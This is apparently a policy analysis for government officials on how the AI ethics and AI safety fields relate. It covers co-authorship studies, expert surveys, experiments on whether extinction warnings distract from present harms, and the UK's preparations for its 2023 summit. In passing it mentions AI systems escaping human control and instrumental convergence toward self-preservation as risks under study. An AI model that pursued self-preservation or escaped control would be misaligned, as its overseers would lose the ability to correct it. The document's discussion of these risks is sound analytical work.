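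Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields is fragile because it depends on so few people. However, when they assigned the labels at random, the best-connected 5% of authors were still on 86.4% of the chains. Prolific authors lie on most of the short routes between any two groups in a network like this, so the concentration is very weak evidence of anything particular to ethics and safety. Roytburg and Miller also claim that the connection weakens much faster than in their simulations once they remove the best-connected authors, but their figures do not support this. After they removed 200 authors, the share of chains that ran through the top 5% fell by 37 percentage points, compared with 39 points with random labels and 59 with random links.

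Connections within AI safety also seem to depend on a few well-connected people. In *What holds AI safety together?*, social science PhD students examined 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that a few researchers with several affiliations held the network together. The result is provisional, since the students asked readers to check their data and one reader objected that 200 papers from an accepted canon were a narrow sample.

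In Roytburg and Miller's network, 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were assigned at random. Yet only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were that close, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly more likely to be within five steps of a randomly chosen safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. AI ethics appears to be a loose collection of groups, so a professor invited from one group may know little about the others' work.

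### How often papers discuss the other field

People can write together without ever mentioning the dispute, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined what the papers themselves contain. They had GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, read 3,536 of their 3,555 papers in full; the other 19 were not available online. The model scored each paper from 1 to 4 for engagement with the other field's positions and, separately, for integration of both fields' concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated scores of 3 and 4 as high and sorted the papers into their four modes:

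| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 1,694 | 1,679 | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | low | high | 24 | 48 | 72 (2.0%) |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 21 | 38 | 59 (1.7%) |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 26 | 6 | 32 (0.9%) |

The word "disengagement" makes the 95.4% figure sound more alarming than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a low score shows only that a paper contains little about the other field. A paper on why a robot's camera fails in fog would count as disengaged even if its authors had never heard of the dispute. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field.

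The two fields differ in the small remainder. Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational. Some argue, for example, that fears about loss of control presume abilities that deployed systems often lack. Safety papers are more likely to be bridging papers and about twice as likely to fall under coexistence, which often means they include ethical concerns without discussing ethics researchers' views. An official who reads only the confrontational papers will therefore get a misleading impression of both fields, especially AI safety, where bridging papers outnumber confrontational ones six to one.

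To check the model's labels, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves. These were all 172 papers that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes and 100 random disengaged ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Wherever they disagreed with the model, they read its explanation and changed their own score if they found the explanation justified, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. These later values partly reflect how persuasive the model's explanations were, so the earlier ones are a better guide to its reliability.

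The model may also have missed some papers. Even if it classified all 100 disengaged papers in the sample correctly, an error rate of up to about 3% among the rest, or around 100 papers, would be statistically plausible. The three rare modes together contain 163 papers. An error of this size would not make bridging common, but the exact ranking of the rare modes is uncertain.

Although the fields rarely discuss each other, they work on some of the same problems, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, one of whom sorted the papers by topic from their titles and abstracts. Both fields study models whose workings nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data, malicious use, and failures on data unlike a system's training data. Both also develop ways of learning what people value and building it into AI systems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the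 wording of the two fields' titles and abstracts has become more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. They caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more uniform.

Bridging papers, which engage with the other field, are mostly about values and governance. Moral reasoning was a topic in 31% of them, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making models robust against attack, which was a topic in 20% of disengaged papers. If a government recruited its joint testing team from researchers who wrote bridging papers, the team could discuss whose values a model should follow, but might include nobody who knows how to break the model's safeguards.

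Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a second OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to record the positions that the 163 papers in the rare modes took on particular risks and remedies. It recorded 1,254 positions and classed 71% as endorsements, 26% as qualified support and 1.4% as outright rejections. This suggests that the disagreements are mostly about conditions and emphasis. The evidence is weak because nobody checked the coding against independent human judgement, and the rejection rate is surprisingly low for a set that includes 32 confrontational papers.

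### How the AI safety community sustains itself

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) tried to explain why people end up in one field or the other, which publication counts cannot do. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, they examined the habits and institutions of AI safety, which they describe as an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: building a community through online forums and career advice, forecasting AI progress, writing research papers, and holding prize competitions.

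One account of a typical path into AI safety begins with a computer science student who worries about the consequences of AI. The student joins a student group, reads books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows online forums about the future of humanity, then takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers from the same forums in the evenings. If this account is accurate, people absorb the community's ideas about which problems matter long before they choose co-authors, so a joint conference would reach them rather late.

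Money helped the community grow. In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker connected to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supported many organisations and projects that spread the community's ideas. FTX went bankrupt the same year and the fund dissolved, but Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong". The community evidently did not depend on that one donor, though it may still depend on a few others.

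Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine AI ethics in depth, so their study cannot show that AI safety is more closed or more dependent on donors than AI ethics is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that comparable research on AI ethics is largely lacking. Ahmed and colleagues' study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* critical of the AI industry. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf's introduction to the issue argues that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. If they are right, conference papers will understate how strongly some ethics researchers object to the industry and to the safety work it pays for.

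AI safety experts can share a culture and still disagree. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024 about how human-level AI might arrive and what could go wrong. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is an AI system with the wrong goals taking control, but more opposed such views than McLean had expected, and he concluded that the field was more divided than an outsider might infer. The interviews show that one safety expert may not represent the others, although 17 are too few to establish how common each opinion is, particularly as McLean changed the questions along the way.

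### What AI researchers believe about the risks

The available surveys mostly compare safety researchers with other machine learning researchers. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) invited 1,090 people and received 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Most of the invitations went to people who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The safety researchers came mainly from a Cambridge fellowship programme, which also funded the survey.

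About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Yet 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them thought both that researchers should be concerned about these risks and that the risks are overstated. An official who sorted experts into believers and sceptics would misclassify this group.

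Another 42% thought that artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined it as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. These answers may have become outdated quickly, since Field warns that rapid progress can make surveys of AI researchers invalid within a few years.

The groups differed most on whether people overstate catastrophic risks. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. However, Field's nine averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. In a group that small, one or two different respondents could have changed the averages noticeably.

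Field suspects that many experts doubt the risks because they do not know the research. Only 21% of respondents said they knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. People who knew the concept better were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Opinion could also affect familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

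Field's own experiment gives his explanation little support. He randomly assigned respondents to read either one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI, then asked for their opinions again. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Reading a short passage is a weak test of what longer study might do, but the result gives officials little reason to expect that a briefing paper on AI safety would bring a divided panel into agreement.

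The survey had no separate group for AI ethics researchers, so it cannot measure the distance between the two communities. Some written answers still resemble the ethics position. One respondent worried less about a machine destroying humanity than about "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another pointed to slow harms such as rising inequality. The survey by Bo and colleagues reached both fields, but it relied on a joint conference, so it probably missed people who avoid such events.

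A far larger survey, which Field cites, suggests that worry about extreme risks extends well beyond the AI safety community. Roughly 40% of the thousands of NeurIPS authors surveyed put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI above 10%. A government therefore cannot assume that a machine learning professor from outside both communities will judge neutrally between them.

### Drawing up an invitation list

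Publication records are a poor guide to what people would advise. A researcher who publishes narrow work on image recognition may still brief ministers on the whole of AI policy. Trade unions, campaigners and many charities rarely publish at technical conferences, so a list compiled from proceedings will leave most of them out.

Co-authorship does not necessarily mean agreement either. Co-authors may simply work in the same laboratory, and opponents sometimes write together to establish where they differ. Conversely, the critics and the supporters of the 2023 pause letter both wanted binding rules for the same companies, but a count of their joint papers would not have shown this. The number of links can also mislead, because a single paper with 20 authors creates 190 links, while sixty papers with three authors each create 180.

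Inviting some of the roughly 228 best-connected authors would not guarantee that both communities are represented. Roytburg and Miller ranked authors by their number of co-authors, so the list would favour the heads of large laboratories whether or not they know both fields well. If several departments used the same list, a small group would also gain a great deal of influence over government advice.

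Well-connected authors are better used as guides who can suggest names, explain one field's vocabulary to the other, or chair a meeting. Most of the seats should go to specialists who know the particular problem and disagree about it. The testing team should include at least one person who attacks models professionally and one who audits systems in use, since people who write bridging papers may do neither. The researchers who wrote the 32 confrontational papers should also be considered, because they are likely to raise objections that more diplomatic colleagues leave unsaid.

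## Experiments on whether talk of extreme risk draws attention from present harms

The distraction claim is that discussion of extreme risks causes present harms to get less attention, money or political will than they otherwise would. If this is true, a government that turns to AI safety researchers for advice may do so at the expense of people whom AI already harms. The claim could be true even while interest in present harms is growing, if that interest would have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

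Erich Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't...*, collected examples of people claiming, in the months after the two public letters, that talk of extreme risk draws attention from present harms. The AI researcher Deborah Raji complained of a "sci-fi narrative" that kept people from problems they could start on immediately. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, thought that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Some within the industry shared the concern, including Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, who feared that speculation would crowd out nearer challenges.

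Hardly anyone explained how the distraction would happen. Grunewald found one exception, an article in Noema magazine whose four authors argued that people and institutions have limited attention and copy one another in where they direct it. He replied that the attention given to extreme risks might come from subjects unrelated to AI, or that worry about one danger of a technology might lead people to notice its other dangers.

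The claim has at least five versions, and each needs its own evidence:

- Public concern: people who hear about extreme risks worry less about present harms.
- Media coverage: journalists who report on extreme risks publish less about present harms.
- Research money: funders who pay for work on extreme risks give less to work on present harms.
- Officials' time: ministers and civil servants who deal with extreme risks spend fewer hours on present harms.
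- Laws: governments and parliaments adopt fewer or weaker rules against present harms.

### The survey experiments on public concern

The best evidence concerns the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

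Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. One group read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

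Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The main questions were whether AI could cause an outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests, some will appear to be supported by chance, so the last column gives their P values adjusted for this. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

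| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
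| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, people rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones and thought AI more capable of causing them, but rated the two as about equal in potential impact.

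The fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 is the result that best fits the distraction claim. A biased decision may have looked less serious next to extinction. The adjusted P value only just missed the usual threshold, but the fall did not recur in the larger Study 3. The plausible range for Study 3, calculated from the published figures, runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large loss of concern is unlikely.

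The article's title makes a stronger claim than its results section, which reports only that the study found no consistent evidence of distraction. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce alertness to present ones. That wording is about right for an experiment in which people read five headlines and answered questions. The experiment could not measure the effect of months of news coverage, and many participants had presumably already heard about AI and extinction by 2024.

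The ratings are also an imperfect measure of attention, because someone can rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten but has limited time to campaign against them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank outcomes, and asked about petitions and support for AI policies. These questions would come closer to measuring priorities, but the main article doesn't report their results.

No independent replication of the experiments appears to have been published. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats them as evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention as unresolved. Later research has mostly addressed other questions. For example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how a book talk at Harvard changed the audience's views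 on extinction, but not their views on present harms, which would also be needed to test for distraction.

### News coverage and internet searches

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the share of warning language in news coverage rose to as much as three times its earlier level, and journalists referred more often to "AI risks" without explaining what they were. Such vague warnings could crowd out reporting on specific harms.

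However, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) reports that news coverage of AI leans towards tangible effects on society. Misuse by malicious actors was the second most common category of risk in the news and the third most common in a large collection of academic papers. Misinformation was also more prominent in the news than in the papers. It is therefore unlikely that extinction dominates coverage of AI. Neither analysis shows how much journalists would have written about present harms if nobody had warned of extinction.

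Grunewald used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to try to estimate whether interest in extreme risk reduces interest in present harms. He modelled searches for 14 topics, organisations and people associated with present harms, controlling for general interest in AI. For ten of them, he could not distinguish the effect of interest in extreme risk from zero. The effect was positive for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, and negative for copyright and "AI ethics". Grunewald mentions copyright as a possible exception to his conclusion but overlooks "AI ethics", where the estimated effect was small. Searches for both still rose considerably over the period.

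The model makes the implausible assumption that nothing else affected both sets of searches. A single lawsuit or well-publicised interview could have affected both. Grunewald calls the evidence weak and says that he works in AI governance, closer to the people who worry about extreme risks. He also found that several prominent critics of the industry, including Bender and Meredith Whittaker, gained Twitter followers faster while extinction was in the news. The debate may therefore have benefited these critics even if it didn't bring more attention to present harms.

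Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report newer search data, up to August 2025, in which searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the two letters and the UK summit. Grunewald had standardised each series, which shows when interest rises but not how low it started. If few people ever searched for extinction, those searches can hardly have displaced many others. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose amid news reports of a present harm, suicides linked to chatbots.

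### Research money and new laws

Grunewald examined research funding through grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of AI ethics organisations. In 2021, Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $0.57 million over five years, or about $0.11 million a year. In August 2023, after the two letters, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $0.44 million a year. Ford also gave DAIR, the institute behind the critics' reply to the pause letter, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms but gave no timetable.

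These figures rule out a sudden collapse in support for the best-known critics. They are much less informative about the field as a whole, since Grunewald's table covers only three organisations and two donors. The table lists no successor to the two-year grant that MacArthur gave DAIR in 2021, although the foundation may not yet have decided on one. Grunewald notes that grants can take many months to arrange, and his funding data end in 2023, so a change in donors' priorities in the middle of that year might not appear in them.

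Grunewald's main legal example is President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud, deception, privacy and lost jobs. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress from both parties had also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and electoral interference, though introduced bills do not always pass. The order shows that a government can respond to extreme risks and present harms in one document, but not whether the sections on bias would have been stronger if officials had written only about bias.

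Timing also makes it harder to blame weak laws on talk of extinction. One form of the argument is that such talk inflates hype and investment, and that the hype then distracts people from harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused the fear. The paper accepts, however, that technology executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract governments from current harms.

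### Officials and limited agendas

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords warned that exaggerated apocalyptic fears must not divert policymakers from more immediate issues. No published experiment seems to have tested whether hearing about extreme risks changes how much time officials give to present harms.

The closest experiment is a US field study, Schiff and Schiff's *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), which worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the control emails only described the think tank. The emails also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. The study measured engagement by link clicks, webinar sign-ups and webinar attendance. Compared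 with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. The emails about ethics attracted as much engagement as those about competition, regardless of party, according to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024).

Legislators will open an email about ethical harm, and a good story draws them about as well as expertise does. But none of the emails concerned extreme risks, and clicking on one takes very little time. Economic competition may draw more of officials' attention away from ethical harms than extinction risk does. *Setting the Agenda for AI*, a dissertation on American AI policy, found that policymakers discussed ethics but partly absorbed it into their concern for innovation and geopolitical rivalry.

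The experiments with the public cannot fill this gap, because a meeting has a fixed number of sessions and seats, while a person can worry about several things at once. For example, if the organisers of a one-day summit devote three of its four sessions to extreme risks, only one remains for everything else. If they reserve 30 of the 40 places for people who know about those risks, a trade union may not get in. This happens even if every voter is as worried about discrimination as before.

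However, crowding out at one meeting does not prove an overall loss. If ministers called the summit only because they feared a catastrophe, the alternative was no summit, and so no session on discrimination. They might also deal with discrimination somewhere else. Grunewald considered the UK's choice to centre its 2023 summit on frontier AI some evidence of crowding out, but weaker than the evidence against it from the American order, because an international meeting suits dangers that cross borders. Settling the question would require checking whether the subjects left off the agenda received time, staff and decisions elsewhere.

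### Does alarm help regulation in general?

Some people expect alarm about extreme risks to raise support for regulating AI of every kind, rather than distract from present harms. Brauner and Chan (2023), who helped to draft the extinction statement, argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that both kinds of harm arise because developers cannot make systems reliably behave as intended and because competition rewards companies for releasing them too soon. They cite the Dutch tax authority, which used AI risk profiles and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. They think independent audits could catch such failures as well as systems that escape human control. This is plausible, but a law against extreme risks might cover only the largest models and not a tax authority's software.

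There is some experimental support for the hypothesis. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that read either a frightening, a hopeful or a mixed article about catastrophic AI risks. All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as another agency approves medicines, and their effects did not differ significantly. She warns that she tested too many things and that readers should interpret the results with caution. People who favour an AI agency after reading about catastrophe may not want it to spend its time on biased hiring software. In a small pilot by Noah Wilson, 56% of participants said an article on superintelligence had made them more supportive of federal regulation, but people may exaggerate such changes when a researcher asks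 about them.

Alarm about jobs has a similar effect. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and a pessimistic political statement about their economic effects raised this by 6.7 percentage points. The pessimistic statement did not clearly make people more willing to act, and optimistic or balanced statements made them about three percentage points less willing to sign a petition.

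Warnings of extinction may also be a poor way to raise support. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public on AI risk, had 1,063 Americans repeatedly choose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last of six themes. The study did not measure whether any message changed minds, so a warning of extinction could still increase support for regulation, even if by less than a warning about jobs.

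### Which versions researchers have tested

Experiments have directly tested only the claim that talk of extreme risk reduces public concern about present harms, and they found little support for it. The claim that such talk takes officials' time away from present harms remains untested, though it matters more to a government choosing its advisers.

| Version | Best available evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
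| Public concern | Three experiments by Hoes and Gilardi | No consistent loss of concern; one near-significant fall that did not recur |
| Media coverage | Counts of themes and wording in the news | Tangible harms remain prominent; displacement untested |
| Research money | Grunewald's list of grants up to 2023 | No collapse for three organisations; effect on the whole field untested |
| Officials' time | Schiff and Schiff's emails to legislators | Ethics attracted as much engagement as economics; extreme risk untested |
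| Laws | Grunewald's review of American policy in 2023 | Present harms stayed on the agenda; effect on the strength of laws untested |

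## How the UK set the agenda and consulted before its 2023 summit

The British government announced its AI Safety Summit on 7 June 2023 and opened it on 1 November at Bletchley Park. In the months between, ministers chose which risks the summit would cover, disbanded two bodies that had advised them on AI, and heard from hundreds of people. They dated most of what they published, so readers can compare what ministers had already decided with what people told them afterwards.

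### From AI in general to the frontier

In March 2023 the government issued a white paper, a document setting out policy plans, which proposed five principles for regulating AI of every kind. SCL's *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee issues interim report on governance AI* (2023) notes that ministers did not initially plan to put these principles into law. More than 400 individuals and organisations responded to the white paper, according to the ministerial statement in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023).

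Officials were also becoming interested in foundation models, which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. In December 2022 the AI Council, a committee of independent experts, urged ministers to build national capability in these models quickly. The council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023) adds that members wanted the government to seek advice from industry, researchers and civil society. In April 2023 the government announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce, as Computer Weekly (2023) reported.

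The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to the Inquirer's *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023). Six days later, all three executives signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

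Sunak's announcement of the summit (UK government, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*) cited that warning and included supportive quotations from five business figures, among them the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but none from an independent researcher or a charity. The summit's planned scope was still "the risks of AI, including frontier systems", which left room to discuss present harms. On 18 June ministers appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*).

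### Two advisory bodies end

The AI Council held its final meeting three days after Hogarth's appointment. Ministers explained in the UK government's *AI Council* (2023) that its members' terms were ending and that a wider group of experts would advise the department. The white paper had already promised to review the council's role, and DIGIT reported that Tony Blair, a former prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, had called for the council to be dissolved. The replacement took time, and a minister's answer dated 26 October, in Parallel Parliament's *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), still describes the new group in the future tense.

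The second body was the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government unit that worked on everyday uses of data and AI. For example, the centre designed a standard way for public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use. The board's eight members came from more than one community and included Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning; Rumman Chowdhury, who works on AI ethics; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

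At the board's final meeting, on 5 September, officials told members that "safety", for the purposes of the summit and the taskforce, meant "long-term frontier risks", according to the CDEI's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Minutes* (2023). Members then warned a visiting minister, John Whittingdale, that this framing could divide the wider field, and suggested that the government define "safety".

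The board also worried that the "surge" of work on the summit and the taskforce would leave too few staff for algorithmic transparency. This is unusually direct evidence for the distraction claim as it applies to officials' time, although the advisers were expressing a worry and did not measure staff hours. The centre also continued preparing a competition for ways to reduce bias in AI. Some of the work competing for staff time, such as a £1 million annual prize for AI innovation, had little to do with extreme risks.

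The government closed the board on 9 September without a public announcement. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* first reported the closure. A spokesperson replied that members had served fixed terms and that the department would now draw on a broader group. Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board* (2023) cites an unnamed former member who said the board could have continued. Both accounts can be true, since ministers can decline to renew a fixed term.

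A pool of experts can be more varied than a board of eight, but officials decide when to consult it and what to ask. The CDEI board had regular meetings and published minutes, and used its last meeting to tell a minister something he had not asked about. An expert in a pool might never get the chance to raise an issue unprompted.

### A new board for the taskforce

On 7 September the government renamed its new body the Frontier AI Taskforce. The first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named seven advisers:

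- Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who had signed both public letters;
- Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment;
- three senior national security officials;
- Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit;
- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, whom the taskforce chose to speak about AI's uses "on the frontlines of society".

Nobody on the list worked mainly on AI ethics. Most of the first partner organisations dealt with catastrophic or security risks. One exception was the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit whose two founders joined temporarily to develop tests of models' social effects.

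Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, who ran a research programme on responsible AI, criticised this reliance on technical experts in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*. They pointed out that engineers had designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, which left women at greater risk in accidents, and that pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, had worked badly on darker skin during the COVID pandemic. In both cases, technical experts had misunderstood whom the product had to protect.

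Vallor and Luger accepted that the government needed technical expertise, and it had little. Hogarth wrote that when he arrived in June, the department had one frontier AI researcher among roughly 1,500 civil servants. Hiring more researchers was reasonable, but the shortage does not explain why the advisory board included a doctor and nobody who studies discrimination by AI systems.

### What the summit would cover

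The UK government published its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* on 25 September 2023. The document defined frontier AI as general-purpose models whose abilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models of the day. Because that threshold rises as models improve, a model can qualify on release and stop qualifying a year later, even if people are using it more than ever.

The definition had also changed within the month. On 7 September, UKTN (2023) reported a version covering foundation models whose dangerous capabilities could severely threaten public safety. The later version requires only that a model be among the most capable, which is easier to apply because people don't first have to agree on whether the model is dangerous.

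The summit would concentrate on two categories of frontier AI risk. The first was misuse, such as a criminal using AI to help with a biological or cyber attack. The second was loss of control, where advanced systems might stop acting in line with people's values and intentions. Officials also allowed for some specialised systems with dangerous capabilities, but left bias, misinformation and mass automation outside the summit's focus.

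They denied that this played down such harms, which they thought existing processes could handle better. They pointed to international work at the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI and the G7, and to the white paper and wider work across government in the UK. The summit had about 100 participants and lasted two days, so there was a good case for not repeating what other meetings covered.

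Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law, replied that the white paper "makes no regulatory changes", Infosecurity Magazine reported. Ministers had left present harms to the white paper process, which added no new duties, although existing law on discrimination and data protection still applied. Six days before the introduction appeared, ministers had told Parliament that they would respond to the white paper consultation later in the year so that they could take account of the summit's outcomes.

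In the UK, the government had set up a central team to monitor AI risks, the competition regulator had reviewed foundation models, and the medicines regulator had a plan for AI in medical devices. This work was useful, but it did not give people wrongly refused a benefit any new right to challenge the decision.

Members of Parliament had taken a wider view. On 31 August the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), set out twelve challenges, including bias, privacy and employment. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, later noted in the committee's *Bletchley Park AI summit* that existential risk was only one of the twelve. The committee wanted ministers to move faster. It feared that Britain would fall behind the European Union and the United States on legislation, according to Advanced Television's *MPs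 identify 12 AI governance challenges*. The government's response was due by 31 October, according to Whittaker's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the UK* (2023). It appeared on 16 November, two weeks after the summit, according to the list of documents in the UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, had tried to influence the scope before the introduction came out. On 7 September Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the 'AI moment'*, called for the summit to cover four kinds of harm:

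- accidents, such as a crash or discrimination in sorting job applications;
- misuse, such as deliberate misinformation;
- harms in the supply chain, such as poor working conditions for people who help to build AI;
- structural harms, such as a few companies gaining too much economic power.

They argued that the danger of an AI system depends heavily on where an organisation uses it, so an old model in a new setting may do more damage than a new model in a laboratory. But they welcomed public research on the most advanced systems and thought testing before release would help against many kinds of harm. They also wanted trade unions, consumer groups and organisations of marginalised people at the summit.

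In the introduction, officials met part of this request by defining AI safety as the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, including psychological and economic ones, at any scale from one person to the whole world. This is close to the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini later defended. The board that had asked for a definition no longer existed when the introduction came out, and the definition had no effect on the summit's focus.

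### Twenty-four events

The summit itself had few places, so the government invited people to contribute beforehand. It counted 24 events and worked with six partner bodies:

| Partner | What it is | Date and subject of its first official event |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute | National institute for data science and AI | 11 October: British strengths in AI safety |
| British Academy | National academy for the humanities and social sciences | 12 October: AI for the public good |
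| techUK | Trade association of technology companies | 17 October: opportunities, risks and solutions |
| Royal Society | National academy of sciences | 25 October: AI safety risks across the sciences |
| Founders Forum | Network of technology entrepreneurs | Not published |
| British Standards Institution | National standards body | Not published |

Ministers attended most of the events. The government also held roundtables for business leaders, venture capital firms and think tanks, and Clifford and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, answered questions from the public online. None of the six partners represents workers or people whom AI has harmed. Charities and community groups took part in some of the meetings, but the government published no list of participants, so it is unclear how many attended or whether any trade union did.

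The UK government published its official account of these events in its *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance on 31 October, the day before the summit. Besides misuse and loss of control, the guidance covers people's concerns about deepfakes, fraud, lost jobs in the creative industries, autonomous weapons, and discriminatory bias. Some asked for a sociotechnical approach and for social scientists to help design the rules. Others worried that complicated regulation would favour large companies over small ones, or wanted the government to address monopoly power.

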